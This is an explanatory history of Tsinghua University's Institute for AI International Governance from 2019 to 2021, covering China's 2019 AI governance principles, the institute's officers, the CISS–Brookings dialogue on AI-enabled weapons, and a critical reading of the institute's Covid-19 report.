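# Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance: the founding years, 2019 to 2021

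## From national principles to a university institute, 2019 to April 2020

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It works on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, ethical norms and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. It focuses mainly on issues that countries have to settle with one another. Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020, with Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, as dean. Xue already chaired the expert committee that had written a set of national AI principles in 2019.

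The institute matters to readers outside China chiefly because of the people in it. Its dean advises the Chinese government, and some of its officers take part in track-two dialogue, which is talks between experts from two countries who do not speak for their governments. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a separate think tank, shares two senior figures with the institute. CISS has held such talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019.

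These connections have lasted. According to the introduction to Xue's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), Xue was still dean and chair of the national committee in the summer of 2026, and that May he had joined a discussion of advanced AI on Capitol Hill at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. In April 2026, the United Nations University placed one of its first hubs in mainland China at the institute, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026).

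### The national committee and its principles

The committee grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in 2017. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads the plan. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* describes the two bodies set up at the ministry's kick-off meeting that November: a Promotion Office, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and an advisory committee of 27 people. Seventeen of the 27 belonged to China's national academies of science or engineering. Xue was one of two members whom the ministry listed simply as professors.

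The governance committee came later and was much smaller. Accounts of its starting date differ by a month. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February 2019. *Translation* (2019), from New America, the Washington think tank that translated the principles into English, gives March and cites Xue himself, which makes March the more reliable date. One guess is that officials agreed on the committee at the Promotion Office's yearly work conference on 15 February and it began work in March.

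Liu also calls the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government", which is misleading because its seven members were outside experts, although officials commissioned their work. Besides Xue, there were four academics, from Shanghai University, Peking University, the East China University of Political Science and Law and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two people from companies: Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, a maker of facial recognition software. According to the preamble to the committee's Chinese text, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Promotion Office set the committee up. Dou (2020), in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, puts it under the auspices of the Ministry of Science and Technology. The two descriptions are consistent, since the ministry leads the plan that the office exists to promote. Huanqiu's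 *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reports an October 2019 speech in which the vice minister Li Meng counted the committee and its principles among the ministry's measures for carrying out the plan.

Drafting the principles was the committee's main task for 2019. It collected suggestions online, put drafts through repeated expert discussion and consulted other parties. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. On 17 June 2019 the committee, whose official English name is the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, published the result as *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The eight principles, in brief, are:

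1. Harmony and human-friendliness: AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values, and people should prevent its misuse.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should remove prejudice and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusion and sharing: AI should be sparing of the environment, narrow regional gaps and the digital divide, and not lead to monopolies over data and platforms.
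4. Respect for privacy: there should be rules for each step in handling personal information, and people should be able to withdraw their consent.
5. Safety and controllability: AI systems should become more transparent, explainable and reliable, and easier to audit.
6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and others should each answer for their part, and users should know the risks in advance.
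7. Open collaboration: disciplines, sectors and countries should work together on AI and its governance.
8. Agile governance: those who govern AI should find and resolve risks promptly and keep improving their methods as the technology changes.

The principles are not binding. They address everyone with a stake in AI development but name no regulator and set no penalty. A year later, Xue told Dou that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the principles, but that companies still collected too much user data and protected it too loosely. His claim about the new policies is a chairman's view of his own committee's work, and Dou names no company that had adopted one.

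The last two principles bear most directly on the institute that followed ten months later. Open collaboration is partly about research across disciplines, but it also calls for countries to hold dialogues and work towards an international governance framework with broad consensus. This is to be done with "full respect" for each country's own principles and practices, which leaves room for a government to join such a framework and keep its own rules at home. The Chinese text goes somewhat further than the committee's English version. It calls for standards and norms as well as a framework, and for respect for how each country governs AI. The official English omits the standards and norms and refers only to how each country develops AI. New America's translation keeps both points.

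On agile governance, the English version is the one with additions. Agile governance generally means regulating a fast-changing technology through early, light and often revised measures instead of one fixed set of rules. Both versions call for respect for the way AI develops, attention to a product's whole life cycle, and continuing research into the risks of more advanced future AI. The last of these was notable in a government-backed text of 2019. Only the English version requires governance to be "adaptive and inclusive" and to involve many stakeholders. The English preamble also refers to the United Nations' sustainable development goals, while the Chinese refers only to sustainable development. The drafters seem to have had an audience of international organisations in mind. One of the drafters, the committee member Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked on both versions,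 according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh in *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*.

At the launch, Xue, the Tsinghua dean who presented the principles, also answered a foreign criticism that AI was advancing quickly in China because the government regulated it laxly. He told Liu that the size of the economy offered "fertile ground" for applying new technology, and that the government was paying great attention to regulation. Other Chinese bodies were writing principles in the same weeks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had released the Beijing AI Principles on 28 May, within three weeks of the launch, and Tsinghua was among the institutions that issued them jointly. On 31 May, an industry alliance had published a draft pledge on self-discipline.

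### What Tsinghua already had

Xue had come to AI from science policy. According to his Schwarzman College biography, *薛 澜*, he earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, worked as an assistant professor at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to teach at Tsinghua. Between 2000 and 2018 he rose from associate dean to dean of its School of Public Policy and Management. By June 2019 he was dean of Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme at Tsinghua. His research covers innovation policy, crisis management and global governance. The biography, which is undated, also lists him as director of the university's centre for science and technology policy, a counsellor to the State Council and a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, the think tank on the American side of the CISS talks.

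The diplomats came from CISS, whose chair in these years was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. CISS's *Security and Strategy Experts Expresses Concern about AI Governance* (2020) describes a dinner on AI governance on 11 January 2020, during the centre's annual forum. The guests included managers from three Chinese AI companies, SenseTime, Megvii and Baidu, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. Tegmark advised governments to start with the issues on which they agreed most, and suggested that China and the United States begin with the non-proliferation of dangerous AI technologies. Xu Yuncheng of Megvii thought that cooperation on governance could improve relations between the two countries. Li Ying of Baidu was less hopeful, and said that companies did not want the two economies to "decouple"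 but could only concentrate on their own development if it happened. The account is the host's own and records no agreement, but it shows that security experts and companies were discussing AI governance together three months before Tsinghua approved the institute.

The university also had a technical AI center, the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which it had opened in 2018 to study basic theory and work with companies on algorithms and hardware. Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google's Jeff Dean As Advisor* names the computer scientist Zhang Bo as the institute's dean and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as head of its academic committee. The institute's stated focus did not include governance.

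Two later Tsinghua institutes have names that are easily confused with I-AIIG's. The Institute for AI Industry Research was founded in December 2020. Its dean is Zhang Yaqin (Ya-Qin Zhang), and it works on applied technology in transport, healthcare and connected devices, according to Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020). The Institute for Intelligent Society Governance does study governance, but mainly how AI affects the running of a society. Tsinghua University's undated *Tsinghua launches Institute for Intelligent Society Governance* describes experiments and systematic studies that should help China modernise its own system of government. ICANNWiki's *Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (Tsinghua University)* gives 2021 as the founding year, which is plausible, since Tsinghua's president named the body among the university's AI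 institutes that December. The Center for AI Governance, which Tsinghua University lists among the centres of its public policy school, is also separate from I-AIIG, since I-AIIG's *About the Forum* (2021) lists it as a partner in an event that I-AIIG organised.

### The founding, the officers and the academic committee

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020 as a "university-level" institute, which puts it under the university as a whole rather than a single school. That suited an institute that had to draw on computer scientists, policy scholars and former diplomats. In its own account, the institute does not describe itself as an arm of the national committee or as the ministry's idea. The visible link between the institute and the committee is Xue, who headed both.

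By December 2021 the institute was describing its mission in terms that have hardly changed since. It studies the main theoretical issues and policy needs of international AI governance. It aims to raise Tsinghua's "global academic influence and policy leadership" in the field, and to give intellectual support to China's active part in it. The seventh principle of 2019 had called for international dialogue and a common framework, and the institute provided a standing group of scholars to prepare China's contribution. An institute with that brief is not a neutral observer of Chinese policy, and I-AIIG does not claim to be one in its *Overview*. Its reports and events are good evidence of how well-placed Chinese experts wanted to present the subject abroad, but weaker evidence of what the government would accept in a negotiation.

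Tsinghua University's (2020) announcement of the institute's first international forum that December lists Xue as dean and Fu Ying as honorary dean. Fu also chaired CISS at the time. Liang Zheng, a professor at the public policy school, was vice dean by December 2021. According to I-AIIG, Liang is also deputy director of the science and technology policy centre that Xue directs.

A second vice dean, Xiao Qian, is also deputy director of CISS. She worked for the foreign ministry from 2003 to 2014, including postings at the embassies in Russia and Britain, then for the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, and helped to organise several series of US-China meetings. I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian* and CISS's *XIAO Qian* both say that she came to Tsinghua in January 2019 and helped to establish both bodies, but neither gives the date she became vice dean. January 2019 was fifteen months before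 the institute was approved, so either Tsinghua was already planning such an institute when it hired her, or the biographies combine two successive jobs. She still held both posts in September 2026, when CISS published her *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), an article on upcoming US-China government talks on AI.

The academic committee needs similar care over dates. Its chair is Andrew Yao, who had the same role at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For the other members the early evidence is from December 2021, twenty months after the approval, and it comes from two lists of speakers, so it is probably incomplete:

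- I-AIIG's *2021 International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum Kicks-off at Tsinghua University* (2021) names three "academic members": Gong Ke, president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations; Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs; and Su Jun, dean of the Institute for Intelligent Society Governance.
- Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021) also has Gong, and adds Zhang Bo and Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who had sat with Xue on the advisory committee of 2017. It describes Ya-Qin Zhang and the American computer scientist Yolanda Gil as each an "academician of I-AIIG", most likely another rendering of the same title.

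If that reading is right, the heads of all three neighbouring AI institutes had a seat on I-AIIG's academic committee by the end of 2021, counting Zhang Bo, who was by then honorary director of his institute. Policy scholars and a former diplomat ran I-AIIG, while most of the known committee members were computer scientists or engineers. Stuart Russell, the British computer scientist at Berkeley known for warnings about the control of advanced AI, is listed in I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* as it stood in August 2026, but that doesn't establish that he was a founder.

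The institute's funding and staff numbers are harder to establish. Its overview mentions resident and nonresident researchers, some from industry, but does not give their number, a budget or the names of any donors. The institute's Chinese website sorts its projects into government projects, company projects and its own research, so ministries and companies presumably paid for part of the work. The only report on I-AIIG's *Annual Reports* page, which covers 2020 to 2022 and is dated May 2024, is the most likely source of firm figures.

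## Talks with American experts on AI and security, October 2019 to October 2021

CISS and the Brookings Institution, not I-AIIG, ran the US-China dialogue on AI and international security. The first round took place six months before Tsinghua approved the institute. The documented links between the dialogue and the institute are two people, Fu Ying and Xiao Qian, and two events. CISS and the institute organised a panel together in June 2020, and the dialogue's two teams presented their findings at the institute's first forum that December. The talks were funded by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest.

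In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, Xiao traced the talks to July 2019, when a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference, brought together specialists from several countries. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu about a dialogue. Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, said that talk of an AI arms race was growing in both capitals while the two sides had very little contact on the subject. He feared that each would build up weapons in response to the other until they stumbled into a conflict that neither wanted. He also thought that norms on AI might begin between two powers and then spread, as norms on nuclear weapons had.

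### The five rounds

Fu led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. Under Fu, the Tsinghua professor Li Bin headed a research team of seven. *The Second Session of "China-US AI Security Dialogue" Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020) names the team's members. They included the secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a specialist in human-computer interaction, and two engineers from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company that supplies the military.

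The teams first met in Beijing on 23 October 2019. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the memos on how AI systems fail were the most useful. If one side believes that its rival does not know about these failures and is rushing ahead without safeguards, it has a reason to cut corners too. Once both sides had shown in writing that they knew about the failures, it was harder for either to use that excuse.

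The next round was in Munich on 14 February 2020, during the Munich Security Conference, with some of the Chinese scholars joining by video. The pandemic then moved the talks online. The October 2020 round was almost certainly held on 26 to 27 October, Beijing time, the dates given in CISS (2020). A CISS summary written a year later gives 31 October, but CISS (2020) was published on 30 October. In that round the participants broadly agreed that the two countries should set up a way to manage crises involving AI.

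The CISS summary gives only the date of the 20 April 2021 round. More than 20 people took part in the fifth round, held by video on 30 October 2021. By then the project lead on the Chinese side was Zhu Qichao of the military's National University of Defense Technology. His American counterpart was Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings.

### Four questions and three points of agreement

The teams kept their discussions confidential until December 2020, when the two leaders published a pair of essays. In Fu and Allen (2020), *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Allen lists four subjects, all concerning AI-enabled weapons, meaning weapons systems that use AI to find, select or attack targets, or to advise the people who do.

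1. Off-limits targets: do these weapons need new limits on what they may attack, and should some places be free of them altogether?
2. Proportionality and human oversight: how can countries use both to avoid escalation that nobody intended?
3. Off-limits data: should there be limits on the data that developers use to train these weapons? Should countries agree not to corrupt each other's training data, for example so that a system takes civilian targets for military ones?
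4. Norm-building: what part should the United States and China play in writing international norms and reducing risks?

The question about data was the least familiar, since older arms control dealt with weapons and where states put them. In her essay, Fu describes how a foreign state could contaminate the data behind a reconnaissance system, causing it to report something false and commanders to move their forces in response. She wanted training data to be lawfully collected, large enough and accurately labelled.

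The Chinese team made two proposals. The first was to grade weapons by five levels of autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The labels resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. Fu hoped the scale would make it easier to settle what humans must do at each level, but she does not say in her essay where one level ends and the next begins, or whether any level should be illegal. The second proposal was a "traffic light" rule for data collection. As CISS (2020) describes it, the rule would prohibit attacks on civilian targets and restrict the weapons to fully identified military targets. Presumably, uncertain targets would count as amber and be referred to a human. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the system, or the people who label its data, sorting targets correctly, which corrupted data would prevent.

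Both teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality, and that the people who develop and operate them should be trained and held responsible for this. They also affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the talks should continue.

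The wording on oversight was loose enough for both teams to accept, and it left open how much a human has to do. Sun Chenghao of CISS returned to the problem years later in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper by members of both delegations. Sun wrote that in many systems that nominally have a human in charge, the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

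### How proportionality applies to an AI-enabled weapon

Li Bin used both legal meanings of proportionality when he presented the Chinese team's work. Under the law on the use of force, which covers when a state may fight, force in self-defence must be in keeping with the seriousness of the attack. Under the law of armed conflict, which covers how a state may fight, the civilian harm a commander expects from a strike must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

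In a hypothetical case, a missile from a coastal battery damages a patrol ship but kills nobody. The ship's country has an AI system that finds missile launchers in satellite images and recommends strikes. Within minutes it lists 40 launchers along the coast, each with a confidence of 95 per cent. If that figure is accurate, about two of the 40 are not launchers, which is a problem of distinction. But even if all 40 are real, destroying them all in return for one damaged ship would probably be disproportionate under the law on the use of force. Nobody could tell this from the images, because it depends on how grave the first attack was.

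Suppose the commander therefore chooses only the launcher that fired, which stands beside a warehouse. The system estimates zero civilian deaths because such buildings were empty in its training images, but 60 people are sheltering inside. The commander must then weigh the value of removing one launcher against a false estimate of the deaths. The 95 per cent figure doesn't reveal the error, because it measures only how likely the object is to be a launcher. An enemy could have caused the same error deliberately by tampering with the training data.

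This is why the teams discussed proportionality and human oversight together. Fu argues in the essay that weapons platforms can hardly tell which attacks are necessary and balanced, so commanders should keep making that judgement. In the example, a commander might prevent the strike if given time to ask about the warehouse, but would add almost nothing if given only ten seconds to approve it.

### Two shared events, and the case for a ban

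I-AIIG's first documented event with CISS came two months after its approval. On 16 June 2020 the two bodies organised a panel on AI after the pandemic, as part of an online conference of the World Peace Forum. CISS's *World Peace Forum Special Video Conference Holds Sub-Forum* (2020) lists Liang Zheng, who chaired it, as the institute's vice president, so he may have held the post from the start. (The same page calls Zhang Yaqin dean of an institute that Tsinghua founded only that December, so someone may have updated the titles later.)

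Xue Lan told the panel that AI is a tool whose role depends on human choices, and that China and the United States should combine cooperation with "healthy competition". Wendell Wallach warned of accidents as people hand more tasks to complex systems. Max Tegmark argued that only global cooperation could solve global problems. Stuart Russell said that people should always know whether they are talking to a machine, that machines should be prohibited from deciding to kill humans, and that there should be no arms race in strong AI.

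Xue and Tegmark spoke at the same event again in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's Capitol Hill panel on existential risks from AI. It took place at the end of April, not in May as stated in the introduction to *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) gives 30 April. Fox News had announced the panel for a Wednesday, which fits 29 April in Washington, and an afternoon event there would have fallen on 30 April in Beijing. The institute's account does not make clear whether Xue attended in person. He told Sanders that international efforts were fragmented, partly because the technology outpaces governance and partly because of geopolitics, and he suggested that the United States and China work together on safety standards and emergency protocols.

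In her essay six months after the June panel, Fu rejects a prohibition close to Russell's. She acknowledges the argument that no weapon should hold power over human life, but thinks that governments will not agree on a total ban and that negotiations would drag on. She writes that militarization is "all but inevitable" at the present rate of development. She therefore prefers to apply existing international law to the weapons and build new rules from there.

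Her argument is a forecast about governments, and it does not answer the moral objection. Nor does the spread of military AI show that a ban on machines that select people to kill is hopeless, since armies could accept that narrower ban and still use AI for reconnaissance and supply. Several of the defects Fu lists, such as uncertain limits on collateral damage and poor interpretability, are reasons to prohibit at least some of these weapons. The difficulty of checking compliance does support her case. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who later led the American team, pointed out in the joint paper with Sisson that an observer can hardly tell a drone with AI software from one without it. But that difficulty would weaken Fu's rules on human oversight as well as a ban.

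The leaders presented their findings to a wider audience on 18 December 2020, the day after the essays appeared. CISS organised the session within the institute's forum, and Xiao moderated it. Fu said that agreement on nuclear weapons had come too late and that cybersecurity had also lacked early rules. She proposed a committee of researchers, officials and policy specialists for AI, modelled on Pugwash, the conferences that brought scientists together on nuclear arms control during the Cold War. Zheng confirms the main points of her speech from a transcript in *China-US relations*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*. Allen argued that a runaway arms race was avoidable and that restraints would be harder to agree once armies had built AI into their plans.

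### Terms and scenarios in October 2021

In the fifth round, the experts moved from principles to method. In one session they compared how each side defines key terms in military AI to narrow gaps in understanding, because two teams can agree on "human control" but mean different things by it.

The other session used five short hypothetical cases in which AI and autonomous systems escalate a conflict. The CISS account does not describe them, but in 2025 Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios, explained to Brookings how they worked. She wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. A case might begin with an accident involving an AI-enabled conventional weapon, and the participants would discuss how it could escalate. The format drew people away from their prepared positions. The two teams took turns writing the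 cases, and Schneider also learned from their choices because they did not always fear the same things. Her first set included the use of AI alongside nuclear weapons, and she was surprised that the group could discuss it.

After the October session, both sides stressed that AI-enabled weapons need safety mechanisms at every stage, from development to operation. Some of the experts also wanted to make more of the research public.

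### What the talks led to

The experts could not make commitments for their governments. Allen wrote that the shared understandings reflected the participants' views, not necessarily their governments'. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, defended the format in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said that it is safe to explore ideas this way because governments can deny any connection with the outcome, and that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues. This deniability also makes the dialogues' influence hard to trace, because a government that takes up an idea has no reason to say where it came from.

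Ambassador Li Song presented China's first position paper on military AI at a United Nations conference on conventional weapons on 13 December 2021, six weeks after the fifth round of talks. According to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organisation, China stated that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that new weapons must comply with international humanitarian law. Both points match what the two teams had affirmed, but this does not show that the talks influenced the paper. CNA does not mention them as a source, and the Chinese team, which had members from a state arms company and later a military university, may well have brought officials' existing views to the talks. China also used the paper to oppose "overstretching the notion of national security" and to call for the removal of barriers in science and technology,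 which reads as a complaint about American export controls.

The dialogue's clearest product is its work on terms. In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed a first group of six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published that spring, explains that they compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies rather than looking for shared ones. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, each team produced its own parallel glossary. The two glossaries first appeared in August 2024, with additions in March 2025 and January 2026. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) objects that the two sides have still not agreed on a single glossary and that the Americans do not use the concept of meaningful human control. The first criticism is correct,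 although a single glossary was not the aim. The second needs qualifying, since the term has its own entry in Brookings' list. Forrest overstated the achievement when he called it a "common glossary".

The largest claim participants have made for the talks concerns nuclear weapons. Brookings reported in spring 2024 that the teams had reached a common understanding that humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in Lima. Kahl told the 2025 discussion that the participants were proud of this, and Forrest went further, crediting the glossary. The order of events fits their account, but Kahl led the American team and Forrest paid for the work, and neither described how the idea reached the two presidents. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* similarly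 claims that the talks helped to prepare the first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. This is plausible, since Brookings had said that preparing such contacts was one of its aims, but there is no direct evidence for it.

The talks' influence is easier to see through the people involved. Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official before he led the American team. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department led China's delegation to a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, where neither China nor the United States joined the declaration. The arms control association's secretary-general on the 2020 team had the same name. If he is the same man, one of the original participants now represents China on the subject.

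The unofficial talks have also lasted longer than the official ones. Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic", because the two governments had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. They then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, a gap Xiao (2026) complained about in September 2026 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Meanwhile, CISS and Brookings held their fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026. According to CISS (2026), more than 40 people attended, and the main subjects were now loss of control over AI systems and their misuse by non-state actors. At the 2025 discussion, Xiao made the modest claim, which seems fair, that the project had met its original aims of communication and mutual understanding, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

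Official contact resumed in 2026. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two sides formally established the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and set the next exchange for November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel resembles the crisis mechanism the experts had wanted in October 2020, although no source connects the two. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that official talks mattered even if they began small, because they showed that Beijing's leaders approved.

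Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which are very different commitments, and he did not say what would count as human involvement.

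## The institute's early research and its place in Chinese AI governance, 2020 to 2021

While CISS and Brookings discussed weapons, the institute studied civilian AI, particularly how governments use and should regulate it. It published little in English at first. The English list on its website, *Research Reports*, has only two reports from before 2022, both from spring 2021. One is the outcome report of its first forum. The other, *AI in the War against Covid-19 in China* (2021), is the fullest example of the institute's early research.

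The pandemic had been one of the institute's subjects from the start. Speakers at the June 2020 panel with CISS discussed how different countries had used AI against the virus, according to *AI must play role in pandemic fight, experts say* (Wang, 2020). The institute held a seminar on the lessons that November, and the report followed in March 2021. At about the same time, its Chinese website carried a lecture by Gong Ke on AI and the UN's sustainable development goals, and the programme of a forum on how companies use and govern data. In its introduction to the December 2020 forum, I-AIIG named privacy, inequality, discrimination and social division as open questions about AI.

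Xue set out the international side of the agenda in *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* (2021), a published panel discussion on the ethics of new technologies. He argued that research ethics could no longer be governed by a group of eminent Western scientists who met, wrote a declaration and expected everyone to follow it. The number of papers on gene editing had risen from 7 in 2012 to 2,750 in 2018, and the field's more than 36,000 authors worked in 92 countries. In a survey of these authors, 40 per cent had never heard of the 60 or so declarations on gene editing, and only 20 per cent had really studied them. The response rate was low, and people who answer a survey on ethics are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't, so awareness across the field may be even lower.

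Xue thought AI had a similar problem. He wanted franker dialogue, a larger role for scientific bodies, and international arrangements that included companies and developing countries. His position was a good argument for an institute like his, and also a warning about documents like the 2019 principles, which his own committee had written.

### The Covid-19 report

I-AIIG argues in the report that China brought the epidemic under control through what it calls "integrative coordination governance". Under this arrangement, the government keeps all the power to decide. Companies and non-governmental organisations spot tasks that suit AI and propose tools before the decision, then run those tools afterwards because they have the engineers, the users and the data. Officials do whatever needs legal authority, such as approving projects and mobilising staff.

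I-AIIG compares this to an assembly line, with "hub units" passing the work from one station to the next. These units are the offices in government, companies and NGOs that deal with the other side. Unlike in ordinary procurement, the companies come up with the tool themselves and often pay for it.

The main example is the health code, a coloured code on a person's phone that showed whether they could move around freely. Around 28 January 2020, someone in a group chat at Alipay, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, suggested replacing manual temperature checks in subway stations with online reporting. The team launched a prototype on 31 January. On 4 February the government of Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, proposed using digital tools to control the epidemic, and it launched the district's code the next day. Police from the city's public security bureau began coordinating and improving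 the design on 6 February. Hangzhou launched a city-wide version on 11 February, two weeks after the chat, and the State Council later promoted it.

The hub unit was the office of the Communist Party committee in Yuhang. Its officials worked with Alibaba's engineers as "product managers", and the office owns the intellectual property in the district's code. I-AIIG names one of the office's civil servants as the code's chief author, but doesn't reconcile this with the story that the product began in a company chat.

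I-AIIG proposes two indicators for judging such arrangements. Integration is how far the motive to govern and the ability to govern have merged, with officials seeking technology and technology companies seeking a public role. Infrastructure maturity is how widely hub units cover government, companies and NGOs. Neither indicator has a scale or a formula, and I-AIIG doesn't calculate either for any city, so readers can't use them to compare Hangzhou with Wuhan or to check whether a higher score went with fewer infections.

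The claimed strengths are agility, portability and "algorithmic thinking". Agility is the speed seen in Hangzhou. Portability means that a tool built for one problem can serve another. For example, the facial recognition companies Megvii and SenseTime adapted their software to measure temperatures in stations, and an environmental NGO that published pollution data had a map of Covid-19 cases ready by 27 January. Algorithmic thinking means restating an administrative problem as a computing problem that has an efficient solution.

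I-AIIG illustrates algorithmic thinking with a case that is easy to check. During an outbreak in Beijing in June 2020, health workers used one test kit for five people, and retested the five separately only if the result was positive. I-AIIG puts the gain in testing capacity at a factor of five. The real gain depends on the share of people infected, p. Each person uses a fifth of a test in the first round, and one more if anybody in the group is infected. If infections are independent and the tests are accurate, the expected number of tests per person is:

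1/5 + 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If one in 1,000 people is infected, testing 10,000 people in groups of five takes 2,000 tests in the first round. About ten groups test positive, and retesting their members adds 50 tests, for a total of 2,050. Testing everyone separately would take 4.9 times as many. If one person in ten is infected, about 819 groups test positive and the total rises to about 6,100, so separate testing would take only 1.6 times as many. Once more than about 28 per cent of people are infected, group testing takes more tests than testing everyone separately.

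Few people in Beijing had the virus, so I-AIIG's figure is nearly right for that outbreak. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed the method in 1943 to screen American recruits for syphilis. It isn't AI, and it doesn't require an AI company or a hub unit.

### Evidence and privacy

The evidence for the report's larger claim is weak. I-AIIG took its cases mostly from news sites, the state broadcaster and companies' own channels, including those of Alibaba Cloud and SenseTime. These cases are reasonable evidence that companies built tools quickly, but not that the tools controlled the epidemic. I-AIIG describes no tool that failed and no region that managed without one. The report's conclusion refers to challenges seen across countries, although its cases are all Chinese. The report mentions the lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January only as the time when governments and companies began developing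 products, yet lockdowns and travel restrictions could explain much of the fall in infections.

I-AIIG is more candid about why the companies helped. The law on AI products was unsettled, and technology companies were holding on to new businesses that "can be taken away any minute", so they wanted the public and officials to trust them.

Privacy comes up mainly here, as a source of distrust that companies have to overcome. I-AIIG writes that the facial recognition companies, by measuring temperatures in stations, proved that collecting people's facial data "can actually create value for society". It doesn't discuss who could see the data behind the health code, how long they could keep it, or how someone given the wrong colour could appeal. It classes mobile operators' records of people's movements as "infrastructure", and mentions the police's role in the code without comment. It also lists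 removing false posts and closing accounts among the tasks platforms performed well, without asking who decided what was false. Less than two years earlier, Xue's committee had called for rules on every step of handling personal information.

Other researchers were more willing to call some of this surveillance. In *China's Use of AI in its COVID-19 Response*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sorted the AI tools in a Chinese government think tank's collection of Covid-19 cases into five groups, including surveillance. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published in June 2021 by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, reported that the monitoring apps provoked criticism within China over discrimination and the erosion of privacy.

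### Agile governance

Speed is also central to agile governance, the theory most closely associated with Xue, but that theory is about regulating AI, while the Covid-19 report is about using AI to govern.

Agile governance is an older idea than the institute. Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* traces it to the World Economic Forum's 2018 white paper *Agile Governance*. The Forum defined it as adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking that involves more than governments. The English version of the national committee's eighth principle seems to borrow from this definition. By 2019, Xue and Zhao Jing, another Tsinghua policy scholar, were applying the idea to China's emerging industries in their own work, not the institute's. Jia Kai and the institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, also wrote about AI governance in these years.

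Sinica's *Agile Governance*, a 2026 podcast interview with Xue, uses the term "pacing problem" for the gap between how fast AI moves and how slowly regulation follows. In a speech translated by Geopolitechs (2024), Xue described a second difficulty, that officials may not know what risks a new AI product brings and companies may not know what officials are worried about. In traditional regulation, by contrast, companies try to evade the rules and officials try to catch them. He also pointed out that preventing the misuse of AI costs much more than misusing it.

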